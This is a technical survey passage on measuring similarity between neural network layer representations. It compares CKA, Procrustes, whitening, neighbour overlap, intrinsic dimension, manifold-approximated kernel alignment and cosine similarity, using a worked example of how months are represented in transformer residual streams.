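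A few inputs can also produce a dominant component. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) revisits the blocks and examines each test image's position along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. In one network the extreme images had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture but a different random seed they had white ones. Leaving out the most extreme 10 percent of images eliminated the block in all three training runs of one deep network. In one of those runs, leaving out 1 percent was enough.

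Nguyen and colleagues confirmed the role of background color with synthetic images. They filled an image with the color of the original photograph's top left pixel, and this solid blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the photograph did. Solid white had a much weaker effect in that network. The choice of kernel mattered less than the choice of images. Blocks were strongest with the linear kernel, but they disappeared with every kernel the researchers tried once the dominant images were removed.

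In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (2022), Davari, Horoi and colleagues deliberately exploited this sensitivity to manipulate CKA scores. According to Murphy and colleagues' summary, moving a subset of the points changes CKA, and targeted changes can raise or lower the score without altering what the network does. For example, the network's classifications can stay the same when points already on the correct side of a decision boundary move further from it.

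One displaced month can dominate the scores for the month circle. If the next layer keeps the circle unchanged but also moves January 10 units along an unused axis, CKA falls from 1 to 0.22 and Procrustes similarity to 0.50, even though a later layer that reads only the original plane still receives a perfect circle. If January has this displacement in both layers and the second layer winds the months round twice, CKA is 0.99, although the layers share only January's displacement. Leaving January out lowers CKA to 0.02. Recomputing the score with each level left out in turn takes little compute and can show whether one level dominates it. Averaging over contexts does not replace this check, because a displaced January remains displaced in the centroids.

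### Outlier coordinates in transformers

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few high-variance "rogue dimensions", often only one to three coordinates, dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in language models such as BERT and GPT-2. These coordinates were often not the ones that mattered most to the model's behavior. Standardizing each coordinate to the same mean and variance largely corrected the distortion.

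*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) describes an even more extreme case, in which a very small number of activations can be up to 100,000 times larger than the others. They occur in fixed coordinates and at particular tokens, typically the first token of the text, and their values hardly depend on the input. The models nevertheless depend on them, because they act as constant terms and concentrate attention on the tokens that carry them.

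Centring removes constants. If a researcher reads every prompt at the same token position and a coordinate equals 1,000 for all of them, subtracting the column mean turns it into zero. But if the researcher mixes positions, and one token in a hundred has the value 1,000 while the others have 0, that coordinate has a variance of 9,900. If the other coordinates have a total variance of 100, it would account for 99 percent of the total variance, and CKA between two layers that both carry it would be almost exactly 1. Excluding the first token or reading all prompts at one position avoids this problem, but neither removes a coordinate that varies with the context.

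A single direction still dominates in more recent transformers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, measured the residual stream on about 500,000 tokens of educational web text. In the transformers Pythia, Falcon, Llama 3 and Qwen2, the first principal component explained a disproportionate share of the variance. The variance was spread much more evenly in Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of fixed size. In the hybrid model Jamba2, the first component's share rose at each attention layer and declined over the Mamba layers that followed. Because the sample pooled tokens from many positions, massive activations may account for part of the dominant direction.

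The direction did not contain a correspondingly large share of the facts a classifier could decode. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz removed the leading principal components and trained classifiers to identify facts such as a person's occupation. Accuracy fell by similar amounts in Pythia and Mamba, although the first component was much larger in Pythia. A change in the months' geometry could therefore leave the dominant component, and any score it determines, unchanged.

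### The case for weighting by variance

There are good reasons to give large components more weight than small ones. Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 that separately trained networks develop similar large components, and that gradient descent learns fastest along them. The BERT experiments partly support giving these components more weight. Deleting the smallest 55 percent of components lowered the classifier's accuracy by only five percentage points, and accuracy stayed well above chance with only the largest 3 percent. Giving large components most of the weight also filters out much of the noise that differs between random seeds.

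The argument has limits, because large components are not always shared or necessary. In the image classifiers, the largest components differed from one training run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues also trained networks without them by adding a penalty whenever a layer's first component exceeded 20 percent of the variance. The blocks disappeared, and accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

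Weighting by variance is reasonable for judging whether two networks are broadly alike, since large components usually reflect major differences between inputs. But it is a poor choice for studying a factor that accounts for 5 percent of the variance, because even losing that factor completely barely changes the score.

### Averaging and subtracting

There are several ways to stop the context from setting the score. The table applies four of them to the 24 prompts.

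| Treatment | Linear CKA | Procrustes similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.994 | 0.90 |
| Average each month over contexts | 0 | 0 |
| Subtract each context's mean | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the first principal component | 0 | 0 |
| Whiten both layers | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Averaging works only if every month occurs equally often in each context. Suppose that 60 percent of the prompts for January to June are questions, but only 40 percent of those for July to December are. The context coordinate then averages to 0.6 for the first six months and −0.6 for the last six. Because both layers share this pattern, CKA between the centroids is 0.36, although CKA between the true month layouts is 0. Balancing the prompts, or averaging within each context before averaging across contexts, removes the error.

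Averaging also makes the result depend on which levels the researcher chooses. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, measured this effect for vowels, whose true arrangement is known from the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. They compared that arrangement with the vowel centroids of 27 speech representations in 15 languages, using the rank correlation between tables of distances. Trained speech models scored 0.0545 higher on average than simple sound features. Two random choices of five English vowels gave estimates of this advantage that differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels had no measurable effect.

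Merging levels can also be misleading. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged 28 English vowel categories into 12, the average score rose by 0.077. The six weakest representations gained 0.12 and the six strongest only 0.03, so coarser categories made the weak ones look better. Months offer few such choices, but a researcher who studies colors, years or character counts must decide which values to include and how finely to divide them.

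Subtracting each context's mean keeps all 24 rows. This helps if the circle's orientation differs between contexts, because averaging across contexts would destroy it. But the researcher must know which contexts to subtract, and any property of the prompts they haven't identified can still dominate the scores.

Removing a direction is riskier than subtracting means. Suppose the context shifts the activations along the axis that holds cos t. Subtracting each context's mean removes the shift and leaves the circle intact. Deleting the axis removes the shift too, but it also removes cos t, which flattens the circle to a line.

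Deleting the first principal component without knowing what it represents can do similar damage. After a threefold stretch, the month centroids lie on an ellipse, and their first component is its long axis, with 90 percent of the variance. Removing it leaves only sin t, so February coincides with June. The first component can also represent context in one layer and months in the next, so that removing it from both deletes different information from each. Removing the component, as Nguyen and colleagues did for the image classifiers, is therefore more useful as a check on what produced a score than as a standard step before computing one.

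### Whitening and its cost

Whitening prevents the context from outweighing the months. If the researcher whitens both layers on the points being compared, and the layers have the same number of dimensions, linear CKA equals the mean squared canonical correlation. In the context example this is 0.33, because one of the three directions matches between the layers.

Whitening gives weak noise directions as much weight as the signal. Suppose two layers hold the same circle of months, and each also has eight coordinates of weak random noise, unrelated between the layers. With many prompts, CKA is almost 1 before whitening. After whitening, only two of ten equally weighted directions agree, and the score falls to 0.2. With twelve centroids that span eleven dimensions in both layers, whitening causes the opposite error, and the score is always 1.

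Estimating the whitening matrix from a larger body of text reduces this problem. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz did this in 2026 to compare the shapes of single relations (types of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital) in Pythia and Mamba. For each fact, they took a sentence from Wikipedia and recorded the residual stream at the last token of the answer, for example "sitcom" for the genre of *The Simpsons*. They estimated each layer's covariance matrix Σ from 10,000 tokens of general web text, then multiplied the relation's centred activations by Σ^(−1/2) and computed linear CKA.

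The covariance used for whitening has to come from general text. If the researchers had whitened each relation on its own data, every relation would have had equal variance in all directions, which would have erased its shape before the comparison. Whitening with the general-text covariance shrinks the directions that vary most across all text but preserves differences in variance that are specific to the relation.

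The two models were much more similar on single relations than on general text. The gap also appeared without whitening, where CKA averaged 0.78 for the relations and 0.52 for general text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that the models organize particular kinds of facts similarly even though they distribute their overall variance differently.

Part of the gap may come from sample size. Their formula is for ordinary CKA, whose small-sample bias grows when variance spreads over more directions, as it does after whitening. For unrelated data with equal variance in 2,048 dimensions, the expected score is about 0.17 with 10,000 points but 0.67 with 1,000. Variance within a relation is spread less evenly, so the actual bias should be smaller. Computing debiased CKA on equal numbers of facts and general tokens would show how much of the gap remains.

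General whitening can also distort a comparison of two adjacent layers by removing a real stretch or adding a false one. If the second layer stretches one direction for all text, whitening shrinks that direction again, so the score no longer reflects the stretch. Whitening turns the month circle into an ellipse if the circle's two axes have different variances in general text. A whitened score is useful for checking whether two layers arrange the months alike after allowing for their general variance, but the unwhitened score is needed to check whether the second layer stretched the circle.

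### Scores for separate components

Reporting the components separately avoids choosing one weighting for all of them. Cloos and colleagues did this by fitting a linear regression from one dataset to each principal component of the other and recording R², the share of that component's variance that the regression explains. For the 24 prompts, fitting from layer A to the next layer gives:

| Component of the next layer | Share of variance | R² |
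|---|---|---|
| Context | 90% | 1 |
| cos 2t | 5% | 0 |
| sin 2t | 5% | 0 |

The table shows that the agreement is only about context. R² does not change when a pattern is stretched, so the researcher also needs the variance of each pattern in both layers. When two components have equal variance, as the two coordinates of a circle do, the software can return any pair of perpendicular axes in their plane, so only the result for the whole plane is meaningful. For components with little variance, R² may mostly reflect sampling error, so the fit needs the same tests on held-out prompts and months as a Procrustes rotation.

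A single score can still be useful if it has a suitable baseline. Khaous and Wisniewski judged every effect against the range between untrained networks and a perfect match. In their vowel comparison, untrained networks scored 0.67 on linear CKA, so a score of 0.7 would have been barely above the baseline. For the 24 prompts, the corresponding baseline is 0.995, the average score after shuffling the months within each context. This leaves a usable range of only 0.995 to 1, which is too narrow for CKA on the full cloud to be a practical measure of how the months changed between layers.

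## Measuring folds that linear comparisons miss

When a layer folds the circle of months, the best linear map from the old shape to the new one leaves 18 percent of the variance unexplained. This is only indirect evidence of a fold, because other causes can also leave variance unexplained. If the next layer only rotates the circle, and the part of each prompt's activation that the month doesn't explain again has variance 9, sampling error alone leaves 18 percent unexplained with about 28 prompts per month, even if the researcher knows the old circle exactly. Bending the circle into the rim of a saddle leaves 36 percent unexplained, although all twelve months stay distinct. Fitting backwards, from the next layer to the circle, doesn't reliably identify a fold either. The fold leaves 50 percent unexplained in that direction, but so does flattening the circle to a line, which is a linear change.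 The ladder of fits therefore needs additional measures that respond directly to bending and merging.

### A circle sent through random networks

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, followed a circle of inputs through deep networks with random weights. Each layer multiplied its input by a random matrix, added random constants (biases) and, in the simulations, applied the S-shaped function tanh to every coordinate. They tracked three quantities from layer to layer:

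- the length of the curve
- its curvature at each point, which is 1/R if a circle of radius R fits the curve best there
- its total turning, the angle through which the direction of travel turns over one trip round the curve.

A circle has a total turning of 360 degrees. Doubling its size doubles its length and halves its curvature but leaves its total turning unchanged. We can therefore tell bending from enlargement by measuring total turning, but not by measuring length alone.

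Let g be the squared speed at which the activation moves as the angle on the input circle increases, and κ the curvature. For very wide layers, Poole and colleagues derived

g_l = χ₁ g_(l−1) and κ_l² = κ_(l−1)²/χ₁ + 3χ₂/χ₁²,

where l is the layer number. The stretch factor χ₁ is the average growth in the squared length of a small disturbance across one layer. It depends on the variance of the weights and the slope of tanh, while χ₂ depends on how sharply tanh bends. Multiplying the two equations gives the squared rate of turning:

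g_l κ_l² = g_(l−1) κ_(l−1)² + 3(χ₂/χ₁) g_(l−1).

The last term is the turning that the nonlinearity adds. If the layers were linear, χ₂ would be zero and the rate of turning would stay the same, however much the layers enlarged the circle.

When χ₁ is above 1, which Poole and colleagues call the chaotic phase, the curve lengthens exponentially with depth. At χ₁ = 1.5, for example, its length grows by a factor of 1.22 per layer and 7.6 over ten layers. Enlarging a curve normally reduces its curvature, but each layer also adds new bends, so the curvature approaches a constant and the total turning grows exponentially too. When χ₁ is below 1, the curve contracts towards a point, and each layer adds less turning than the one before. Simulations with 1,000 neurons per layer closely matched the equations.

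A curve can therefore become extremely tangled in an untrained network. Poole and colleagues propose random networks as a baseline for judging trained ones. For the months, this would mean measuring the curve on the same prompts in an untrained copy of the language model. Their equations don't give that baseline directly, because the networks they studied had no attention or residual stream.

One can measure the total turning of a path through the twelve centroids by adding up the angles between successive steps (January to February, February to March and so on). The total is 360 degrees for the original circle, the turned circle and the stretched circle. It is 660 degrees for the folded months, because the path reverses direction at April and October, and 720 degrees for the double winding.

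This measure is very sensitive to noise. With 84 prompts per month and errors spread evenly over thousands of coordinates, the original circle would already measure about 900 degrees, and pure noise would give 1,440. One can remove most of this bias by splitting the prompts into two halves, whose errors are independent, and computing each dot product between a step from one half and a step from the other.

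### Overlap of nearest neighbours

A simpler approach is to check whether each month keeps the same neighbours across layers. For each month, the researcher lists the k nearest other months in each layer, calculates the share that appears in both lists, and averages this share over all months. The result is 1 if all neighbours stay the same. For unrelated layers, it averages k/(n − 1), where n is the number of levels. With two neighbours among twelve months, this is 0.18.

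In the original circle, January's two nearest neighbours are December and February. After the fold, January's nearest neighbour is July, at distance 0, and February, June, August and December tie for second. If we break such ties at random, the average overlap is 0.40. In the double winding, every month's nearest neighbour is the month half a year away, and four others tie for second. The overlap is therefore 0.25, not far above chance.

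Neighbour overlap also responds when adjacent months merge in pairs. It falls to 0.63, while CKA, SVCCA and Procrustes similarity all stay above 0.9.

Stretching can lower the overlap without merging any months, so a low overlap doesn't prove a merger. The threefold stretch lowers it to 0.83 because February ends up closer to December than to March. A tenfold stretch lowers it to 0.58, below the value for the pairwise merger, although every month remains distinct. The overlap can also be 1 when distances have changed, because the measure ignores changes that leave the lists intact.

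Checking which neighbours changed helps separate these cases. In the fold, every month is still 0.52 from the months before and after it, and the overlap falls only because months that were far apart are now close. If a layer instead tore the circle open between December and January, those two months would move apart. It is therefore worth reporting both how far apart the new neighbours were in the earlier layer and how far apart the old neighbours are in the later one.

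Noise that is spread evenly over many coordinates adds about the same amount to every squared distance, so it rarely changes the lists. But it hides whether two months coincide, because with 84 prompts per month, the centroids of two merged months would still lie about 0.46 apart. The split into halves also helps here. We subtract one month's centroid from the other's in each half, then take the dot product of the two differences. If the errors in the halves are independent, this product equals the true squared distance on average, which is 0 for merged months.

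### Distance along the curve

A straight line between two months can cut across the shape. If the order of the months is known, adding the straight-line distances between successive months approximates the distance along the curve. From January to July, this sum is 3.11 in the original circle, where the straight-line distance is 2. After the fold, the sum is still 3.11, but the straight-line distance is 0. After the double winding, the sum is 6 and the straight-line distance is again 0. April and October distinguish the two cases because they coincide only in the double winding.

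Modell and colleagues used a method that doesn't require knowing the order of the points. They joined each point to its K nearest neighbours, choosing the smallest K that kept the graph connected (10 for the years of the twentieth century), and used the length of the shortest path between two points as their distance along the curve. For the 365 dates of the year, in embeddings from one of OpenAI's text models, these lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. They tested each factor in one set of representations at a time, so they did not measure how the distances changed between layers.

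One way to compare two layers is to compute the path lengths between all 66 pairs of months in each layer and correlate the two lists. The table uses a variant that joins each pair of months within a threshold distance of each other, using the smallest threshold that keeps the graph connected.

| Next layer | Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | Correlation of path lengths | Total turning |
|---|---|---|---|
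| Turned | 1 | 1 | 360° |
| Stretched threefold | 0.83 | 0.94 | 360° |
| Folded | 0.40 | 0.49 | 660° |
| Wound twice | 0.25 | −0.32 | 720° |

Modell and colleagues warn that such graphs are prone to "short-circuits", single false links that cause enormous errors in the distances, and that researchers often have to remove them by hand. The stretched circle already has two minor short-circuits, because February and December are close enough for the graph to link them directly, as are June and August.

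The link between January and July in the folded layer is a real feature of the shape, but in a single graph it looks like a short circuit caused by noise. Someone who routinely removed such links could delete the fold. Checking whether a link reappears with a separate set of prompts before removing it reduces this risk. Adding up the distances between consecutive months avoids false links, but it accumulates the error of every step. With 84 prompts per month, noise would increase the circle's measured length from 6.2 to about 8.3.

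Another line of work measures folding from which units are active. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each network input produces a pattern of active and inactive units. *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) treats these patterns as points in a separate space and measures how far the network's representation in that space departs from convexity. A follow-up, *The Space Between* (2025), extends the measure to other activation functions. Applying it to months would require a continuous path of inputs from one month to the next. Text does not supply such a path, but one could interpolate between the months' embeddings.

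### Intrinsic dimension

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) explains intrinsic dimension with cities on a globe. Each city has three coordinates in space, but latitude and longitude are enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimension is two. Principal component analysis gives the correct dimension only if the points lie on a flat surface.

A common estimator, TwoNN, uses the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If points are scattered at random with locally even density over a d-dimensional surface, the share of points whose ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds x is x^(−d). Maximum likelihood then gives

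d = n / Σ ln(r₂/r₁).

Ansuini and colleagues applied the estimator to the layers of image classifiers in 2019. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) follows their set-up, with 500-image samples from the largest ImageNet categories and several well-known pretrained networks. Modell and colleagues cite the 2019 work among many studies that found that representations lie on low-dimensional surfaces that bend through more dimensions. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023), Valeriani and colleagues combined TwoNN with changes in which points were neighbours. They found that transformer representations expanded and then contracted over the layers.

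For the months, intrinsic dimension is the least useful of these measures. The circle, the ellipse, the folded arc and the double winding are all one-dimensional, so even a perfect estimator would give 1 for each. TwoNN also gives wrong estimates when the levels are evenly spaced. Every month on the circle has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so all the logarithms are 0 and the estimate is infinite. After the fold, ten months have a neighbour at distance 0, which makes the estimate 0.

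Even with many randomly scattered points, the dimension estimate can change for reasons unrelated to folding. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can make a surface of several dimensions appear one-dimensional. Noise inflates the estimate. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) addresses this with Gride, an extension of TwoNN that uses more distant neighbours, which makes the estimate less sensitive to small random displacements.

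The closest application to a single factor is *The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (2026), which separates tokens by part of speech in four models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Representations of closed-class words, such as prepositions, expanded earlier and collapsed sooner than those of open-class words, such as nouns. Changes in the neighbourhoods explained the expansion and collapse. Part of speech is a factor in the sense used here, but the dimension describes how tokens vary within one part of speech, not how the centroids of the parts of speech are arranged.

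### Narrow kernels and manifold-approximated alignment

CKA with a narrow RBF kernel is also meant to compare neighbourhoods, but it needs enough levels for several to fall within its bandwidth, and twelve points are too few. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance, the circle and the folded months score 0.68, while shuffling the months gives 0.69 on average. The double winding had the same problem.

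Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, adapt the kernel to each point instead of using one bandwidth for the whole layer. Their measure, manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), works in four steps:

1. Find each point's k nearest neighbours and set its similarity to all other points to zero.
2. Let similarity fall exponentially with the distance beyond the nearest neighbour.
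3. Adjust the rate of this fall separately for each point, so that every row of the similarity table has the same sum.
4. Subtract the row means and take the cosine between the two layers' tables.

MKA gives closer neighbours more weight. If all k neighbours had equal weight, the score would reduce to (n × overlap − k)/(n − k), which is neighbour overlap approximately corrected for chance. The equal-weight score is 0.28 for the folded months and 0.10 for the double winding.

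Islam and colleagues ran a test that resembles the merging of levels. They placed 500 points on five concentric rings, collapsed one ring after another onto the next until one remained, and compared each stage with the original. A good similarity measure should fall steadily as the rings merge. SVCCA failed to track the collapse, as did CKA with a bandwidth equal to the median distance. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every number of neighbours they tried. CKA with a narrow bandwidth also did well, so the failure came from weighting long distances rather than from CKA's formula.

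Another test compared a spiral with an S-shaped curve, using 1,000 points in the same order along each. Median-bandwidth CKA gave the pair a low score and gave higher scores to distorted versions in which the curve had disappeared. MKA and the narrow kernel scored the true S-curve highest. MKA can therefore detect that a layer has bent a curve without changing its neighbourhoods, whereas CKA mostly reflects the change in long distances.

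These results on artificial shapes did not hold for every kind of network. Islam and colleagues also ran a benchmark of six tests, including whether similarity decreases with the distance between layers and whether it tracks differences in accuracy. MKA had the best average rank on image models, but ordinary CKA clearly did best on the language models BERT and ALBERT. None of the experiments followed a single factor through a network. Using MKA for that would also require a measure of scale, because MKA adjusts every neighbourhood separately, which removes much of the information about stretching.

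### Twist around a loop of inputs

*Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) proposes a measure of how a representation changes along a closed path of inputs. Holonomy is the rotation that remains after carrying a set of directions around a loop. On a globe, an arrow carried from the pole to the equator, along the equator and back to the pole can return pointing another way, even if no one turned it during the trip.

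In their method, the researcher whitens one layer's activations and chooses a small loop of inputs. For each step around the loop, Procrustes alignment finds the rotation R that best maps the cloud of activations near one input onto the cloud near the next. Multiplying the rotations in order gives H, and the score is

h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p),

where I is the identity matrix and p the number of coordinates. The score is 0 if nothing has turned after a full trip and at most 1. CKA cannot measure this, because it compares sets of points without regard to any path between them.

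Sevetlidis and Pavlidis tested small classifiers of handwritten digits and the image classifier ResNet-18. For each test image, they made a loop of twelve inputs by moving its pixel values in a small circle. They report that h grew with the size of the loop and was nonzero in a layer where aligned activations had a CKA of 0.987.

These measurements may be unreliable. The algorithm in *Gauge-invariant representation holonomy* (2026), the version with a supplement, uses the same cloud of points at both ends of every step. The best rotation from a cloud to itself is no rotation, so h should be 0 for any network. For loops of radius 0.1, the reported averages for ResNet-18 are between 0.0000003 and 0.0000006, about the size of rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic. In the supplement, a network without nonlinearities also scores 0.0000003, though its true value is 0 and the main text gives a much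 smaller number for this control.

The link to robustness is also weak. Across four ways of training, h correlated at 0.94 with accuracy on images altered to fool the network. But the model with the highest h classified only 12 percent of ordinary images correctly, close to the 10 percent expected from guessing. After controlling for ordinary accuracy in individual training runs, h's correlations with accuracy under two kinds of attack were 0.22 and 0.28, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero.

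One experiment produced a larger effect and came close to varying a single factor. It moved a handwritten digit one pixel at a time around a square and back to its starting point. In a network designed to treat shifted images alike, h was 0.0000008, compared with 0.0003 in a network that handled shifts less consistently. The printed algorithm would give 0 for both, so the difference is hard to interpret without knowing what the code computed. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis leave transformers to future work.

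The months form a loop, so they would suit a version of the method that aligns two different clouds at each step. Each month has 84 prompts, one for each offset. One could align January's cloud with February's, matching prompts with the same offset, and continue through the year back to January. If each activation were the sum of a month mean and an offset mean, all twelve clouds would be shifted copies of each other and h would be 0. If h were nonzero and stayed so on new prompts, the arrangement of the offsets would depend on the month. But shifting a cloud doesn't change h, so a layer could move January's centroid onto July's without affecting it.

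## Adjacent layers of transformers since 2024

A transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so adjacent layers share whatever the update leaves unchanged and are highly similar by default. To interpret a score, a researcher needs to know how much similarity this addition alone would produce. It also matters whether the measure ignores rotation, because all layers write to the same coordinates.

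### CKA in terms of the update

Let X be the representation matrix of one layer, F the centred matrix of its updates, and Y = X + F the representation matrix of the next layer. The equation also holds for month centroids if each row of F is the mean update for one month. Substituting X + F for Y in the formula for CKA gives

CKA(X, X + F) = ‖XᵀX + FᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖XᵀX + XᵀF + FᵀX + FᵀF‖).

If no coordinate of the update correlates with any coordinate of the stream, FᵀX and XᵀF are zero, and the score is ‖XᵀX‖/‖XᵀX + FᵀF‖. If the update also spreads its variance over the same directions as the stream, in the same proportions, this becomes

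CKA = 1/(1 + ε²),

where ε = ‖F‖/‖X‖ is the relative size of the update. An update a tenth the size of the stream gives 0.99, and one half its size gives 0.80. Updates in unused directions lower the score less. If a layer adds a double winding of half the circle's radius to the circle of months, CKA is 0.80 when the winding lies in the circle's own plane and 0.97 when it lies in an empty one.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, extend the calculation to a whole stack of layers. They assume that every layer adds an update with the same covariance and that updates from different layers are uncorrelated. CKA between layer i and a later layer j is then i/j. For adjacent layers it is i/(i + 1), which is 0.50 for layers 1 and 2, 0.91 for layers 10 and 11, and 0.97 for layers 31 and 32. CKA between adjacent layers therefore rises with depth, even though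 every layer adds an update of the same size.

In simulations by Gahtan and colleagues with n = 10,000 points in p = 1,024 dimensions, unrelated layers had a mean adjacent CKA of 0.093, which is the expected small-sample bias p/(p + n). When they instead accumulated unrelated updates over 32 layers, the mean was at least 0.911 for every update size they tried.

Adjacent layers are similar by default only if each update is small compared with what has already accumulated. GPT-2's first layer, where Song and Zhong measured an elevenfold growth in norm, is an exception. If the update were perpendicular to the embedding, this growth would make the cosine between the embedding and the layer's output about 0.09, close to the values they found.

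### Sixteen models against the baseline

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen language models and averaged each passage's token vectors in every layer. The table compares the mean CKA between adjacent layers in six of the models with the mean of i/(i + 1) for a model of the same depth.

| Model | Layers | Uncorrelated updates | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
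| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.81 | 0.856 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.84 | 0.972 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.964 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 0.93 | 0.910 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.94 | 0.973 |

All sixteen models except Gemma-3-12b exceed the baseline expected from uncorrelated updates, but the margins are small compared with the raw scores. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a CKA of 0.964, which is only 0.06 above its baseline.

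The researchers also combined the scores for all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all layers are alike and equals the number of layers if all are unrelated. Uncorrelated updates give just under 2, and fifteen of the models scored lower than that. Correlations between updates from different layers largely explained these lower scores, while the sizes of the updates did not. Gemma-3-12b scored like the other models once the researchers scaled every token's vector to length 1, which limits the influence of massive activations.

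Layers can be this similar even without training. Llama-3.1-8B had an effective depth of 1.47, compared with about 1.12 for copies with random weights, so training made its layers less alike. In Qwen3.5-4B, training made the layers more alike, lowering the effective depth from about 1.50 to 1.09. An untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful second baseline for CKA too.

### Rotation in shared coordinates

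Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing separately trained networks, because the directions they use for concepts can differ by chance rather than because of what the networks compute. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained a 12-layer language model several times from different random seeds. Even after two of the models were aligned by the directions used to read out their predictions, their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions.

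The representations in adjacent layers of one model cannot be rotated independently, because the layers share one set of axes. If the representation of the months rotates by 30 degrees between layers 10 and 11, layer 11's update must have caused the rotation. In *ARO*, Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026) use the residual stream's shared rotational symmetry to design an optimizer that can apply one rotation across several layers.

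Trained models also seem to favour particular axes, contrary to theory. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales the updates to each parameter separately. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) found in *Transformer Dynamics* that the activations of individual coordinates are strongly continuous from layer to layer. Coordinate 7 in one layer therefore tends to resemble coordinate 7 in the next, and an alignment that can mix coordinates discards this information.

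A layer can rotate a shape by adding an update to it. Suppose the vectors for the months form a circle, and the layer adds to each vector a copy of that vector, turned by 90 degrees in the circle's plane and scaled by 0.55. The circle turns by 29 degrees and grows by 14 percent. To move the circle into an empty plane without changing its size, the layer must cancel the old circle and write a new one, which takes an update 1.41 times as large as the circle. Linear CKA between the circles before and after the update is 1 in both cases.

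### The case for plain cosine similarity

*Tracing Representation Progression* takes shared coordinates as a reason to use a simpler measure. *Tracing Representation Progression* (2025) proposes subtracting each layer's mean, computing the cosine between an input's vectors in the two layers, and averaging over all inputs. Unlike CKA, this needs no table of similarities between inputs, and it changes when a representation rotates. For the month circle, the two measures give:

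| Next layer | Mean cosine | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Turned 30° in its own plane | 0.87 | 1 |
| Turned into another plane | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched threefold | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| Folded | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Wound twice | 0 | 0 |

Cosine similarity and CKA together distinguish more cases than either does alone. A cosine near 0 with a CKA near 1 indicates a rotation, while a stretch lowers CKA more than the cosine.

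The experiments used DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. The average cosine similarity between each layer and the final layer followed the same trend as CKA. Since CKA ignores rotation and cosine similarity does not, this match suggests, according to the paper, that residual connections leave little or no rotation between layers.

That inference is too strong for a single factor. If the months account for 5 percent of the variance and the only change between layers is that their circle moves into a previously empty plane, the cosine between the two full representation matrices is still 0.95. The cosine between the month centroids is 0.

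According to *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026), cosine similarity is also sensitive to minor changes in prompt formatting and gives no compact summary of the path through all layers. The paper instead joins each prompt's vectors from every layer into one long vector and applies principal component analysis to the resulting vectors. For the months, averaging over balanced prompts already reduces the effect of formatting, and a comparison of two layers doesn't need a summary of the whole path.

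### Near-linear steps

In 2024, one result made transformer layers look surprisingly simple. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before it. They centred both matrices, scaled them to size 1 and computed

linearity = 1 − min ‖XA − Y‖²,

where the minimum is over all matrices A. In decoder models from the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, the score was around 0.99.

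Gahtan and colleagues repeat the term "Procrustes similarity" from the paper's abstract, but the name is misleading because A can be any matrix, not just a rotation. The score therefore corresponds to an unrestricted linear fit.

The residual connection also makes a high linearity score easy to reach. If A is the identity matrix, the only error is the update F, so the score is at least 1 − ‖F‖²/‖Y‖², where Y is the next layer's activations. If the norm of F is a tenth that of Y, the score is at least 0.99, even if the update has no linear relation to the layer's input.

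Razzhigaev and colleagues saw this problem. They reported that the blocks' outputs were small compared with the residual stream, and that the updates left after subtracting the previous layer's activations were significantly less linear. Some layers of OPT-1.3B also had a few tokens with much larger errors than the rest, so a high average can hide strongly nonlinear steps on particular inputs.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of adjacent layers towards a cosine of 1. The updates became less linear, and the larger model's mean score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, rose from 43.3 to 46.1. Fine-tuning existing models on specific tasks instead made the updates more linear in all 28 combinations of model and task. Adjacent layers can thus look very similar whether or not the computation between them is close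 to linear.

Fitting a block without its residual connection avoids the problem. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) uses least squares to find the best linear approximation to each feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes every token separately). It concludes that how well the approximation fits depends on training rather than architecture. Some blocks are so close to linear that a single matrix with an eighth of the parameters can replace each one with almost no loss. Such a close fit to the block alone is stronger evidence of linear computation than a score of 0.99 on the whole residual stream.

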